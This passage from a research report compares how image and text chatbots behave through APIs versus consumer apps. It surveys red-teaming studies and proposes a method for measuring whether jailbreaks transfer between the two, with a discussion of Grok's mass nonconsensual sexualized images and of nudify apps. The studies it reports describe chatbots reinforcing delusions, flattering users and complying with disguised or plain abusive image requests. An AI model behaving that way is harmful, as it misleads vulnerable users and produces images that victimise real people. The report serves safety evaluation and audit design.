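The numbers are out of 100 pairs. All three judges found the app stricter more often than the API, but this is weaker evidence than Lipphardt and colleagues suggest when they conclude that apps consistently apply more restrictive moderation. For ChatGPT, GPT-4o judged the app stricter in 18 pairs and the API stricter in 13. If the two routes were equally strict, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance nearly half the time. GPT-4o's split for Gemini was 18 to 9, and one at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in eight. The human annotators saw a difference in only 14 of 200 pairs.

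Claude's counts are far too lopsided to be chance, but they may reflect its criteria for moderation. Its labels matched the human annotators' on only 14% of the ChatGPT pairs. The ChatGPT app's answers were also about twice as long as the API's on average, which left more room for warnings and disclaimers. A judge could count those as moderation even when the answer contained everything the user wanted.

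The team also used a classifier, a small model that labelled each answer separately as moderated or not. It labelled 86% of the ChatGPT app's answers as moderated, compared with 26% of the API's. For Gemini, the API's share was higher, at 89% compared with 78% for the app. Whether Gemini's app or API appears more moderated therefore depends on the judge. The same could easily happen with pictures, where judges disagree about what counts as gore or hate.

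The study included no harmless questions for comparison, so it can't distinguish stricter moderation of sensitive subjects from a generally more cautious style.

### Long conversations with a troubled user

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) studied how chatbots respond when a user slides into delusion or conspiracy theories. An AI model played the user in 56 conversations of 20 turns each, based on 14 opening messages. The researchers tested each opening on both GPT-4o and GPT-5, through both the API and the ChatGPT app. For the app, research assistants copied each message across by hand.

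Two assistants then graded every answer. They gave each instance of harmful behaviour, such as treating a delusion as true or giving dangerous advice, a strength from 1 to 3. The results are average totals per turn:

| Model | API | App | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.70 | 7.40 | 5.3 ± 3.9 |
| GPT-5 | 1.95 | 2.26 | −0.3 ± 1.5 |

GPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than in the app. It also hardly ever suggested outside help through the API, but did so about 40 times as often in the app. GPT-5 did slightly worse in the app, but the difference is well within the margin of error calculated from the standard errors that Kirgis and colleagues report. This suggests that the large gap for GPT-4o had shrunk or disappeared for GPT-5.

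These tests should have avoided the mismatch in the McGill audit, because OpenAI's documentation described the API's GPT-5 chat model as the version then used in ChatGPT. But the deployment layers could still differ, and a provider can store the model's weights less precisely in one product to save money. OpenAI had also announced that ChatGPT might pass sensitive conversations to a different model, and there was no sign that the API did this.

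The gap also shrank as conversations got longer. At first, GPT-4o reinforced delusions and raised the emotional stakes more through the API than in the app, but after about 15 turns the two were level. This could matter for image attacks that use repeated edits, because an app might refuse early requests and comply with later ones.

These results don't measure jailbreaks, because the simulated user was willing to be led but wasn't trying to get forbidden content. A model that flatters a deluded person may still refuse to explain how to make a weapon.

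### Tests with tighter controls

The Stanford audit by Wang and colleagues controlled the conditions most carefully. They compared seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on nine benchmarks between March and May 2026. For each question, their software opened a fresh chat, selected the model and prepared the API request, then sent the question through both routes within seconds so that an update between the two tests couldn't explain a difference. They turned off memory and chat history and ran every question five times.

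An earlier refusal in a chat can strongly affect how later image requests are handled. In *The Violation State* (2026), a chat product refused 116 of 120 harmless image requests after an earlier refusal in the same chat, but none of 40 in fresh chats. A tester who sent a list of attacks through one long chat could therefore wrongly conclude that the app was stricter than the API.

Other researchers have deliberately used accounts with a history. In *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026) asked 15 volunteers to give personality questionnaires to chatbots they had used for more than six months. Such accounts are closer to real use, but their histories could explain any differences between their answers and the API's.

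In the Stanford audit, accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API, and all seven systems did better there overall. Individual results varied much more. GPT-5.4 was 19 points more accurate through the API on a test of common sense, while GPT-5.3 did slightly better in the app on a test of social bias (93.9% against 91.5%).

The team then tried to make the API behave like the app. They added publicly circulated copies of the apps' hidden instructions, which may have been incomplete or out of date. The average size of the accuracy gap, ignoring its direction, fell only from 6.5 points to 6.4. Changing the randomness of the answers made no significant difference in any of eight trials, and changing the amount of reasoning made a modest difference in only one case.

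The app was less consistent than the API when asked the same question again. The instructions explained most of this difference, since adding them made the API nearly as inconsistent. If the same holds for attacks, a jailbreak would be less repeatable in an app, and a test there would need more tries to reach the same precision.

Even so, a study of accuracy and bias is only indirect evidence about attacks. Lower accuracy in the app doesn't show that the app is easier or harder to jailbreak, because getting a maths question wrong is different from doing what an attacker wants. The benchmark questions were also single messages, so the study didn't test attackers who adapt to the model's answers.

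The seven systems' rankings through the API only loosely matched their rankings in the apps, with an average rank correlation of 0.52, where 1 would be a perfect match. The rankings matched closely (0.96) on a test where scores ranged from about 12% to 63%, but hardly at all (0.11) on one where every system scored between about 92% and 96%.

The McGill results follow a similar pattern. Claude's large advantage through the API remained in the app, but ChatGPT and Gemini, which tied at 62% through the API, were 28 points apart in their apps. An API test might therefore identify a provider that is much safer than the rest, but it would be a poor way to choose between two with similar scores.

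### How the gap changes with the product and the version

In one of the largest and newest matched studies, *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) collected 57,000 answers from four products. They measured sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to please the user when it should disagree. Their prompts came from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong.

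| Product | Sycophantic answers through the API | Sycophantic answers in the app |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% | 60.5% |

These figures combine four kinds of sycophancy, and DeepSeek's reversal was much larger in one of them than in its total. To measure that kind, Klem and Peters told each chatbot about the same quarrel twice, once from each side, and counted it as sycophantic if it said the writer was not at fault both times. DeepSeek did so in 82.3% of cases through the API and 43.0% in the app. The other three products were more sycophantic in the app on this measure.

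Chance is unlikely to explain the differences between the apps and the API. Klem and Peters put every prompt through the apps three times and reached the same conclusion in each round for 15 of 16 comparisons. Wang and colleagues had earlier run the same kind of test on a smaller sample, and they also found Gemini 3 Flash more sycophantic in the app than through the API.

Three teams tested GPT-5.3 or its variants in 2026. The models resisted more jailbreaks and did slightly better on the bias test in the ChatGPT app than through the API, but they also flattered users more. The teams used different accounts, and the McGill team mostly got the mini model. Still, the results give no reason to expect the same gap between app and API for every kind of behaviour, and a gap in written answers may not predict one in pictures.

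The gap can also change quickly. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 results for GPT-5's API with an August test of the same API model that used the same opening messages. In August the harmful behaviour outweighed the helpful behaviour by about ten to one, and by October that ratio had roughly reversed. Comparing the August API results with the October app results would have been badly misleading.

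Steel and colleagues had begun testing Gemini's API when the app started to show a newer version, so they repeated the API tests on that version. The overall success rate rose only from 58% to 62%, but successful self-harm attacks fell from 10 of 12 runs to 4 of 12, while successful cyberbullying attacks rose from 1 of 6 to 6 of 6. Without the repeat, they would have compared an old API model with an app that mostly used the new one, and might have credited the app with self-harm protections that came from the update.

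*Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), a study of how readily chatbots endorse a pseudo-scientific claim, followed several products over time. Higher scores mean more endorsement. GPT-4.1 scored 34.7 through the API and 12.6 on the web, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 15.0 through the API and 35.7 on the web. In November 2025, Grok 4.1 Fast scored almost the same on both routes, with 74.8 through the API and 71.7 on the web. In the next round, its API answers still scored a steady 75, but its web scores had fallen sharply, many of them to zero. A prediction based on the new API score and November's small gap would have missed that Grok had largely stopped endorsing the claim on the web.

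## How to test whether an image attack transfers

Measuring the transfer gap for images requires sending the same attacks through an API and an app under matched conditions, then having people compare the results. A provider, or an auditor with the provider's permission, could do this with existing tools. Outsiders without permission could do only part of it.

### The matched test

The tester first chooses a fixed set of attack prompts, so that nobody can adapt them to one route during the test. In the McGill audit, an AI model wrote new messages as each conversation developed, and Steel and colleagues discarded about four in ten attempted runs because that model had used the wrong language or revealed that it was running a test. Discarding more runs on one route than on the other could create a false gap between their results. For an attack that takes several messages, the tester can record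 the whole sequence and replay it on both routes.

The test also needs two sets of control prompts. One asks for the same forbidden pictures without disguise, to show how much the attack contributes. On Nano Banana Pro, more than three quarters of Choi and colleagues' political requests worked undisguised. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of their undisguised requests to an older text model 50 times, using a setting that made its answers vary a lot. Of those requests, 83% succeeded at least once. The best jailbreak in an earlier study had reached 88% on that model, although that study used a different judge to score the answers.

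The other control set contains harmless prompts that resemble the attacks, such as a medical illustration or a painter covered in red paint. If the app refuses many of these too, it may be safer only because it refuses more prompts in general.

The tester must collect the same number of images per prompt from the API and the app. If the API returns three images per request and the app returns one, the tester should send the prompt to the app three times for each API request, using a new chat each time. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared eight attacks on text models and found that, on one model, an attack led another by 32 percentage points, then trailed it by 50 after the researchers changed how many answers each could produce and how one of them searched.

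Filters can change overnight, so the tester sends each prompt through both the API and the app within the same hour, in random order and with the app's memory off, much as the Stanford team did for text. The tester spreads the prompts randomly over several accounts so that no single account's age or history skews the result. The provider should keep the model version fixed until the test ends.

Suspending accounts helps protect the app from attackers, but it also leaves gaps in the data when testing the filters. The provider could exempt the test accounts from suspension and measure separately how many attacks an ordinary account can send before losing access.

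The same people should label all the pictures without knowing which route produced them. Software can remove file names and other identifying data, and give every picture the same size and format. If an AI judge screens the pictures first, the tester must check its errors on each route separately. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the measured success rates are 60% and 46%.

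People should also confirm every success the judge reports, because each extra draw is another chance for a false alarm. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless pictures will wrongly flag about 3% of prompts with three draws each. That is almost as high as the human-confirmed success rate for nudity on GPT-Image-2.

### What to record

If the tester records only success or failure, nobody can tell which layer stopped an attack. These five records are more useful:

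| Record | What happened | Where it points |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The user gets a reply in words and no picture | The chat model, or a check on the request |
| Rewriting | The image model received a different prompt from the one the tester sent | The chat model |
| Blocked output | The model made a picture, but the user never saw it | The output filter |
| Softened picture | A picture arrived without the forbidden element | Rewriting, or the image model's training |
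| Full violation | The user saw the forbidden picture | No layer stopped it |

The chat model may rewrite the prompt whether the picture is blocked, softened or forbidden, so rewriting needs its own yes-or-no column. If the picture is mild and the chat model had removed the forbidden element from the prompt, the rewriting probably made it mild. If the prompt reached the image model unchanged, the image model probably softened the picture.

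An outsider testing ChatGPT normally can't see the rewritten prompt and may not be able to tell whether the prompt or the picture was blocked. The provider's logs would show both.

These records matter even when the two success rates are equal. Suppose the API stops most attacks with its output filter, while the app stops just as many by refusing. A new trick that works only against refusals could then succeed more often in the app than through the API.

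### Why selected attacks do worse the second time

Researchers usually try an attack on a second system because it worked on the first. Attacks chosen this way tend to succeed less often on any other system, even one with identical protections, because some of the first successes were luck.

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 attack prompts. A hundred are strong and succeed on half of all tries, and the other 900 succeed on 2%. In one run through the API, about 50 strong prompts and 18 weak ones succeed. The researcher keeps these 68 and tries them again:

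| Test of the 68 selected attacks | App protected exactly like the API | App halves every attack's chance |
|---|---|---|
| First API run | 68 (100%) | 68 (100%) |
| Second API run | 25 (37%) | 25 (37%) |
| App | 25 (37%) | 13 (19%) |

Without the second API run, the researcher would report that 63% of the attacks fail in the app, even when the app adds no protection. The fair comparison is between the second API run and the app, which is 37% against 19% in the last column.

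Luck can greatly affect the results of real tests. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025), a study of text models, reports that among jailbreak prompts run ten times each, nearly one in five received both the lowest and the highest possible scores.

The correction takes relatively few requests because only the successful attacks need to be repeated. If 46 of 1,400 prompts succeed, generating 30 more images from each of those 46 takes 1,380 requests and gives a reasonable estimate of each attack's chance of success.

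Re-running an attack corrects for lucky results, but the attack may also work better on the system where it was developed. *RISE* kept the approaches that had scored best on the API it was attacking, so some of their success may come from quirks of that API's filters. A fresh run on the same API would not remove this advantage.

Testing in both directions can show whether the app is better protected than the API or whether attacks just work best where they were developed. The tester develops one set of attacks on the API and another in the app, with the same number of practice requests, then sends both sets through both routes. Suppose the attacks developed on the API succeed 10% of the time there and 5% in the app, a gap that could have either explanation. If the attacks developed in the app succeed 10% of the time in the app and 5% through the API, the two routes are about equally hard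 to attack, and each set works best where it was developed. If those attacks instead succeed 4% of the time in the app and 8% through the API, the app is better protected.

Few outsiders could run the second half of this test, since developing attacks in the app may take thousands of forbidden requests.

### How many prompts the test needs

The test needs a large sample when attacks rarely succeed. The table uses the standard formula for comparing two proportions, given in *Statistical primer*, a guide for medical researchers. It assumes 80% power, meaning the test would detect a real fall of the stated size four times out of five, and a 5% significance level, meaning it would report a difference one time in twenty if there were none.

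| ASR through the API | ASR in the app | Prompts per route | Pictures per route, at three draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.27% | 2.45% (a quarter lower) | About 6,500 | About 19,600 |
| 3.27% | 1.64% (half) | About 1,400 | About 4,200 |
| 13.33% | 6.67% (half) | About 320 | About 950 |
| 86.25% | 43.13% (half) | About 20 | About 60 |

The first three rows use *RISE*'s rates for nudity on GPT-Image-2 and DALL·E 3, and the last uses Choi and colleagues' rate for political pictures in ChatGPT. A test with 500 prompts per route, about the size of *RISE*'s second stage, is large enough to detect a halving from 13.33%, but it would miss a halving from 3.27% about six times in ten.

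A small test with no successes in the app is very weak evidence that the attack doesn't work there. If 60 attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 5%, at the 95% confidence level. An attack that works 3.27% of the time would fail 60 times in a row about one time in seven, even if the app had no extra protection. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 attempts with no successes.

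Using the same prompts in the API and the app can reduce the number of prompts needed. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for such paired comparisons, and *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) explains that pairing reduces the error when the two sets of results are positively correlated. To detect the fall from 3.27% to half that, about 480 prompts would be enough if every attack that worked in the app also worked through the API. If successes in the app and the API were unrelated, the test would still need about 1,400.

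The test needs more prompts when results are not independent. Three pictures from one prompt are not three independent results, and *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, warns that treating repeated samples as independent understates the error. The same applies to prompts that are variations on one idea. Suppose each idea produces 20 prompts, and the differences between the routes have a correlation of 0.05 within an idea. The usual correction multiplies the required sample by 1 + 19 × 0.05, or 1.95, so the test needs about 2,700 prompts instead of 1,400.

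A tester who covers five kinds of forbidden image on two products makes ten comparisons. If the comparisons were independent and there were no real differences, the chance of at least one false positive at a 5% significance threshold would be about 40%. *evalci* corrects for this across every comparison, including any the researcher would rather not report. It is simpler to name one main comparison in advance and treat the rest as exploratory.

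Even a test large enough to detect the gap gives only a rough estimate of the share of attacks that carry over. With 1,400 prompts and a 3.27% success rate, about 46 attacks would work through the API. If half of them also worked in the app, the 95% margin of error for that share would be about 14 percentage points.

### From the bare API to the full app

Comparing attack results from the API and the app can show that they differ, but not why. To find the cause, the tester can send the same attacks through a series of setups, each adding a feature of the app that the previous one lacked.

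| Setup | What it adds | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|
| Image API, standard filters | Starting point | Anyone with API access |
| API with the app's chat model | Refusal and rewriting | Anyone, if the provider offers that model |
| The same, with the app's hidden instructions | The provider's instructions | The provider; outsiders need leaked copies |
| The same, with the app's own filters | Any filters the API lacks | The provider |
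| App with a new account, memory off and a fixed model | Account checks and the app's software | The provider; outsiders if the app lets users choose the model |
| App as people normally use it | Memory, web search and automatic choice of model | Anyone with an account |

If the success rate falls from 10% to 4% when the chat model is added and stays at 4% in later steps, the chat model is probably the cause of the gap. If the rate falls only at the last step, the app may be switching to another model, or memory may be interfering with the attacks. A developer setting such as OpenAI's "low" needs a separate test.

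The order in which a tester adds the layers affects how many forbidden pictures each one appears to stop. In the figures from OpenAI's test of Images 2.0 in instant mode, the prompt check appears to stop 529 if the tester adds it first, but only 60 if the tester adds it after the picture check. A provider can account for this by also testing the full app with one layer switched off at a time.

Outsiders can run the first two setups and the last, and approximate some of those in between. Wang and colleagues divided the path of a text request into nine layers and listed what they could do about each. Even after controlling every visible setting, they couldn't see exactly which model version the app used or how the provider's servers handled the request. If results differ between the second setup and the last, an outsider therefore can't tell whether a filter, an instruction or a different model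 caused the difference.

### Permission, law and disclosure

Generating 4,200 pictures through the API costs a little over $100. Testing the app is slower. Wang and colleagues limited their software to 150 questions every three hours to avoid overloading the chatbots, and at that pace 4,200 requests would take 84 hours.

Providers may limit automation, and they commonly ban attempts to get around their safeguards, even by hand. A researcher who tests without permission risks losing the accounts partway through the test.

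Outsiders also can't simply open a new account for every attack. Some apps don't let users turn memory off, so an earlier attack could influence a later one. Steel and colleagues considered using new accounts to avoid this, but decided against it because Google and Meta in particular check phone numbers, devices and behaviour at sign-up, and creating thousands of disposable accounts might itself break the rules. They searched their transcripts for references to earlier chats and found none, but memory can affect an answer without the chatbot mentioning it.

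Sexual images of children are illegal to make or possess in many countries, even when the child is AI-generated, so an independent test has to leave them out. Steel and colleagues excluded this category. For sexual deepfakes, they tested only whether chatbots would help a user find tools to make them, and called on future audits to test the image generators themselves.

Such an audit shouldn't create sexual pictures of people without their consent, which is also a crime in some places. Testers can use invented adults or volunteers. Reuters used volunteers: its reporters submitted photos of themselves and each other. But a provider may protect real people's faces more strictly than invented ones, so results for invented adults may not apply to deepfakes. The tester also needs secure storage for the pictures and reviewers who know what they will see. *RISE* let its annotators skip any image.

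*RISE* also commits to coordinating with the affected companies before publication. But if a tester reports the API results before testing the app, the provider may fix a shared filter in between, which would make the app look safer than it was. It is better to test both the API and the app first, then report the successful attacks privately and give the provider time to respond before publishing the rates. A later retest should include reworded attacks as well as the originals, since small changes were enough to get past OpenAI's fix for Mindgard's prompt.

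Researchers have proposed a "safe harbour" in which providers promise not to sue or suspend people who test in good faith and follow agreed disclosure rules. Companies already authorise some attacks on their own terms. Steel and colleagues cite a programme in which 405 people tried to break one of Anthropic's text safeguards and Anthropic paid $95,000 in bounties. Regulators could also require access. Canada's Bill C-63, which lapsed in 2025, would have created a commission with audit powers, and Bill C-34 revives much of its structure.

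Researchers who get access through the provider may receive a different version from the public one. Wang and colleagues point to audits of social media platforms, which found that data supplied by the company may not match what users see. An auditor could check by typing a random sample of the harmless control prompts into ordinary accounts that the provider doesn't know about. If the refusal rates differ from those on the official test accounts, the auditor has probably been testing a different version from the public one.

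## What counts as real-world risk

Even an exact measurement of the transfer gap between APIs and consumer apps wouldn't show how many people an attack harms. An API attack can matter even if it fails in consumer apps, where most people make their pictures. Judging risk only by whether an attack works in both places treats three quite different situations as one.

| Situation | Who is harmed | Skill and money needed | What can stop it |
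|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary user sees a harmful picture they didn't request | The viewer, especially a child | None | Output filters, age checks |
| A person abuses an app by hand | The people in the pictures, and anyone the pictures deceive | Typing, plus a free or paid account | Refusals, filters, account suspension |
| A person or business abuses an API at scale | The people in the pictures, possibly thousands of them | Some programming and a few cents per picture | Filters, loss of the API key, app stores, payment companies |

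The assumption best fits manual abuse. It fits less well when a user sees an unwanted picture without having attacked anything, or when a business works through an API and never needs to open the app.

### Pictures nobody requested

A user who asks for a birthday card and gets a picture of a corpse won't have disguised the prompt or tried 50 versions of it. An attack success rate, whether measured through an API or a consumer app, is therefore a poor measure of the risk that users will get harmful pictures they didn't ask for. A better measure is the share of ordinary requests that produce such pictures.

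Even a tiny share of harmful, unrequested images could matter. OpenAI's products make about 4 billion images a week, so one in a million would be 4,000 a week. Tests with hostile prompts in OpenAI's system cards can't show the real rate, because ordinary users don't write such prompts. Mindgard's gory pictures from ChatGPT can't show it either, because Mindgard wrote its open-ended prompt to test the safeguards.

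Even a simple output filter should help here, because the user isn't trying to get past it. But a third-party app may have weaker filters than ChatGPT if its developer chose OpenAI's "low" setting. For that app's customers, a test of ordinary prompts through the API could be more informative than a test of ChatGPT.

Consumer apps can also expose people to images that someone else requested, whereas an API returns an image only to the program that requested it. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images on X in nine days, according to The New York Times' *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026), and other users could see them.

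### Grok in January 2026

The Grok episode is the largest documented case of people abusing an image generator by hand. In late December 2025, X added a feature that let users edit pictures on the site by asking Grok. Many used it to undress women in photos.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 of children. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 images from 29 December to 9 January and scaled the results up to the 4.6 million that Grok made in that period. An AI-assisted analysis classified 12,995 of the sampled images (65%) as sexualized, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

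With a sample that large, the margin of error on the 3 million figure is only about 30,000 images. The figure for children is proportionally less precise, with a margin of about 4,500, because it is based on roughly 100 images in the sample. Neither margin accounts for mistakes by the AI that classified the images.

The definition of "sexualized" makes a much bigger difference. The New York Times conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of the images posted, or 41%, were sexualized images of women. Bouchaud's *Grok Unleashed*, a study by the European organisation AI Forensics, examined 20,000 Grok images collected from 25 December to 1 January and found people in minimal clothing in 53% of them. About 81% of those people appeared to be women, which implies that roughly 43% of the images showed women in minimal clothing, close to the Times' share.

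None of these figures is a count of victims. CCDH didn't assess whether the people in the pictures had consented, according to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*. Some users may have edited photos of themselves, and one victim may appear in hundreds of pictures. The publication Indicator reports that Copyleaks, an AI-detection company, looked specifically for nonconsensual images and conservatively estimated about one a minute in the stream it observed on 31 December. CCDH's total works out at about 190 sexualized images a minute. The two counted different things in different sets of pictures, so the true number of nonconsensual images could be far from either figure.

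Even the lowest of these figures amounts to large-scale abuse, and some of the pictures were cruel as well as sexual. Indicator reports that Grok accepted a request to put a Holocaust survivor in a swastika bikini.

The response also shows why "the consumer app" can be too broad a category. X limited image editing to paying users on 9 January, but Grok's separate website still made graphic sexual images for free, according to a timeline by Futurism. X restricted the feature further on 14 January, but Engadget reported that the standalone Grok app could still undress people in photos.

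A better filter on new requests doesn't remove pictures that have already been generated. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that sexualised deepfakes were still available on Grok's platform.

### Weak rules and jailbreaks

Most of this abuse needed no clever attack. Users made short, plain requests, according to *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026), an AFP report carried by SpaceDaily. Grok's maker, then called xAI, had also chosen to allow more sexual content than its competitors did. It introduced a "Spicy Mode" for such content in August 2025, according to TechSpot. That month, the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, warned xAI that Grok was "essentially a nudification tool waiting to be exploited", according to Deepfake Watch.

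A user may get a picture that looks forbidden because the provider's rules allow it, because the safeguards fail to block a plain request that the rules forbid, or because the user disguised the request. Only the third case involves the kind of attack that *RISE* and similar studies search for, although the broad definition of a jailbreak also covers the second.

ChatGPT and Gemini had an enforcement problem in December 2025. *Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes* (Mwende, 2025) summarises a report by the magazine WIRED, which found people on Reddit exchanging tips for turning photos of clothed women into pictures of them in bikinis. In one case a user posted a photo of a woman in a sari and asked others to undress her, and another replied with a deepfake. In WIRED's own limited tests, basic English prompts were enough to produce such images.

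OpenAI told WIRED that it had loosened some restrictions on adult bodies in nonsexual situations earlier that year, but still forbade altering someone's likeness without consent. A photo and a request for a bikini don't reliably show whether the woman agreed, so a stricter filter would also block people editing their own holiday photos.

WIRED's tests didn't measure a success rate, and no one has estimated how many such pictures ChatGPT and Gemini users made. WIRED's report shows that the abuse happened in both apps, but not that it approached the scale of Grok's.

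Looser rules can also distort the attack success rate. If a provider allowed a type of picture that it used to forbid, testers who follow the provider's rules would stop counting those pictures as successes, so the rate would fall even if the model produced the same images. Testers need a fixed definition of harm to compare an API with an app, or one year with the next.

Whether a jailbreak transfers from an API to a consumer app matters much less when plain requests already work in the app, as they did with Grok on X.

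### Why a low success rate can still matter

Where the safeguards do stop plain requests, an abuser can keep trying. White Circle's attack produced nudity on GPT-Image-2 for 3.27% of prompts, which sounds low. But if each prompt has an independent 3.27% chance, the chance that at least one of 50 works is:

1 − (1 − 0.0327)⁵⁰ ≈ 81%

If an app's extra protections halved the success rate of each attempt, the same person would still have about a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. The app would be twice as safe as the API by the usual measure, but it would still fail more often than not against someone willing to spend an hour on it.

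This calculation gives a high estimate of an abuser's chances. White Circle generated three pictures per prompt, so 50 prompts mean 150 pictures. With only one picture per prompt, the chance could be as low as about 42%. The 3.27% rate also depends on a long search beforehand. White Circle's prompts described a nude woman in text, whereas someone who wants to humiliate a classmate has to get the app to edit a real photo, which may be easier or harder.

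The most doubtful assumption is that each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others. Suppose one idea in ten works about a third of the time and the other nine never work. The average success rate is still 3.27%, but a person who tries a single idea 50 times has only about a 10% chance of success, because that idea probably never works. If they try a fresh idea each time, the chance goes back up to 81%.

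Bans reduce the risk too. Suppose every failed attempt carries a 5% chance that the provider closes the account:

| What happens over 50 prompts | Chance of a success at 3.27% | Chance at half that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts, no bans | 81% | 56% |
| Independent attempts, 5% chance of a ban after each failure | 40% | 24% |
| One idea tried 50 times, and only a tenth of ideas ever work | 10% | 10% |

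In this example, the ban reduces the abuser's chances more than halving the success rate does. The 5% is invented, because providers don't publish how quickly they act, and a banned user can start over with another account. In the last row, halving the rate makes almost no difference, because an idea that works a sixth of the time will almost certainly succeed within 50 tries.

OpenAI uses bans in this way for the worst content. On 16 November 2026, it announced new measures against child sexual abuse material in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. ChatGPT may warn people who seek such material, suspend them temporarily, or remove their accounts permanently after repeated violations, according to EconoTimes' *ChatGPT May Warn Over CSAM Requests; Repeated Violations Could End Accounts* (2026).

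If OpenAI bans abusers faster in ChatGPT than on the API, the app could be much safer in practice even if attacks succeed equally often on both.

Money is a weaker obstacle. Making 150 pictures through the API costs less than $4.

### Nudify apps

Some businesses offer the abuse as a service. Their "nudify" apps and websites turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude, so customers need no skill at writing prompts. In September 2023, more than two years before Grok's editing feature, 24 million people visited such sites, according to an estimate by the analysis company Graphika reported in *'Nudify' apps that use AI to undress women in photos are soaring* (Murphy, 2023).

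Ordinary app stores have been an important source of these tools. Thorn, an American child-protection organisation, asked young people about deepfake nudes. Of those who admitted making them of someone else, 70% had downloaded the app from their device's app store, according to Safer by Thorn's *What is AI-Generated CSAM?* (2026). These are everyday consumer apps, but we would learn nothing about them by testing ChatGPT or Gemini.

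The victims are overwhelmingly women. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 46 women, about one in six of the Parliament's female members, and four men "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography.

That headline combines several kinds of exposure. Manipulated sexual images of eight members, all women, were online at the time. Those eight are about 3% of the women in the Parliament. The names or portraits of 22 members appeared on "gateway" pages, which link to nudify tools. The search also counted old search-engine records of pictures that may have disappeared or never existed. A gateway page harms the person on it by inviting strangers to make such a picture, but it doesn't prove that anyone did.

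The harm from nudify apps is well documented, but there is little documentation of how much API jailbreaks contribute to it. Operators of these services rarely disclose which image model they use, and neither the visitor numbers nor the audit of politicians can show how many depend on an API from OpenAI, Google or another large provider. This is the biggest gap in the evidence for API abuse at scale.

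The risk may be small for the best-protected APIs, because attacking them is hard to turn into a commercial service. In White Circle's tests, roughly one request in 140 produced a successful prompt on GPT-Image-2. At 2.5 cents a request, each success would cost about $3.50. Customers would also have to wait through an average of about 139 failed requests, and the service would risk losing its API key on every attempt.

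A more reliable attack would change this. If the 70% to 80% success rates in *When the Prompt Becomes Visual* held for undressing photos of real people, a nudify business could afford to use the API. Such a business would also find poorly protected image services more attractive than GPT-Image-2.

### The open-weight argument

An abuser may not need OpenAI or Google, because anyone with a suitable computer can download an open-weight model and run it without the provider's filters or an account that could be suspended. Shultz and colleagues want the EU's rules on nudify apps to cover the misuse of these models.

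A jailbreak on a commercial API may add little harm if a determined abuser can already make the same image at home. This is a strong objection to treating every API attack as a serious risk, and it applies best to the people most able to use an API at scale. A programmer who can automate thousands of requests and sort the results can probably also run an open-weight model, which would be cheaper and wouldn't refuse.

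The argument that abusers could use other tools is much weaker for abuse by hand in a consumer app. Nudify sites had existed for years when Grok's new feature arrived, yet people used Grok to make millions of sexualized images. Some of those users would otherwise have gone elsewhere, but it is hard to believe that all of them would. Grok was built into a social network that already had the victims' photos, and it posted the results where other users could see them. Convenience seems to have mattered more than whether the technology was available.

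The availability of open-weight models is also irrelevant to a child who sees an unwanted picture in a third-party app, because the child wasn't trying to get one.

The risk also depends on how good the alternatives are. If a commercial model makes more convincing fakes than any open-weight one, a jailbreak lets an abuser make fakes they couldn't make on their own computer. The difference may be slight for a crude fake nude, but a forged newspaper page with readable text could require the commercial model. This advantage will change with every new release.

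### What EU law covers

The EU's AI Act distinguishes between AI systems and general-purpose AI models, not between APIs and apps. It applies to companies that supply either, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), but its new ban on nudification covers only systems.

The AI Act ban took effect on 2 December 2026. It prohibits supplying or using an AI system that makes realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the conditions, which differ for providers and deployers (the people or organisations that use a system).

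A provider breaks the law if the system's intended purpose is to make such pictures. It also breaks the law if the system lacks reasonable safeguards and such pictures are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that can be achieved without significant technical modification. A deployer breaks it only by using the system for the purpose of making such pictures.

The intended-purpose test therefore applies to a company that builds a nudify app, whether it uses a commercial API or an open-weight model. For a general image generator such as ChatGPT or Gemini, the argument will be about safeguards. According to the law's explanatory notes, reproduced in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, safeguards should account for foreseeable attempts to get around them, and providers should correct reported failures. The notes aren't binding on their own, but courts use them to interpret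 the law.

A jailbreak that works through disguised wording requires no technical modification, so it could count against the provider. It is unclear whether a 3% success rate makes the outcome "reproducible". The provider would have more difficulty defending itself if an attack kept working after someone had reported it.

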